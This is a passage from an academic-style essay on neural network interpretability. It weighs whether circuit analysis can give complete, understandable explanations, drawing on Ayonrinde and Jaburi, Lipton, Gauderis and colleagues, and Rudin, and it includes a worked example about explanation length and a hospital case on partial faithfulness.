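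Ayonrinde and Jaburi do argue for a related claim, that every well-trained network has a single ur-explanation. They adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories in predicting new observations would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts new cases very well probably represents real features of the world, and an explanation that predicts a network's activations at every layer and passes tests by intervention probably matches the network's own steps.

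The argument gives some reason to trust a well-tested explanation, but less reason to think it is the only one. Jaburi co-wrote a study of networks that combine rearrangements, in which interventions seemed to support an account even in a network that the account could not fit. Gauderis and colleagues add that a network's layers are partly an implementation choice, since the same computation can be spread over more or fewer layers. None of this shows whether people can understand the steps, because a network could represent the world accurately with concepts that nobody can follow.

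Evidence from attribution graphs and weight-sparse models suggests that people can understand networks only in part. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that networks may have memorised some answers or may rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

If circuit analysis provides transparency, it would do so for particular behaviors and not for whole models. A person might know how a language model decides which quotation mark closes a string but not how it decides whether to refuse a request. Such a model would fail Lipton's test of decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every part. Gauderis and colleagues instead treat completeness as a matter of degree. A decision tree has a complete interpretation because every part has an explanation that people can understand, while interpretations of neural networks are partial in practice. This is the best argument for placing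 circuit analysis on a spectrum, since each newly explained part makes a network's interpretation more complete.

The two ends still differ in how long an explanation may be. Lipton limits it to what a person can work through in reasonable time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow as much time as a person needs, along with memory aids and other tools, and suggest only that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters. If the length in words were the number of parameters raised to the power 0.9, a network with ten billion parameters would need an explanation of a billion words. Reading it nonstop at 250 words a minute would take more than seven years, so people could understand each page and still not understand the network in Lipton's sense.

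A partial explanation also brings back Rudin's worry that users can't tell which cases an explanation gets wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that researchers might measure "most" of a network's behavior by the share of variation explained, but that could hide the cases that matter. Suppose a hospital's network makes predictions for 10,000 patients, and researchers can explain exactly how it does so for all but the 100 who have a rare immune disorder. The explanation covers 99 percent of the patients but none of those the doctors worry about most. Gauderis and colleagues' measure of faithfulness can at least reveal this gap, because it lets users choose which inputs to check. The hospital could require the explanation to be accurate for those 100 patients and accept a rougher one for the rest.
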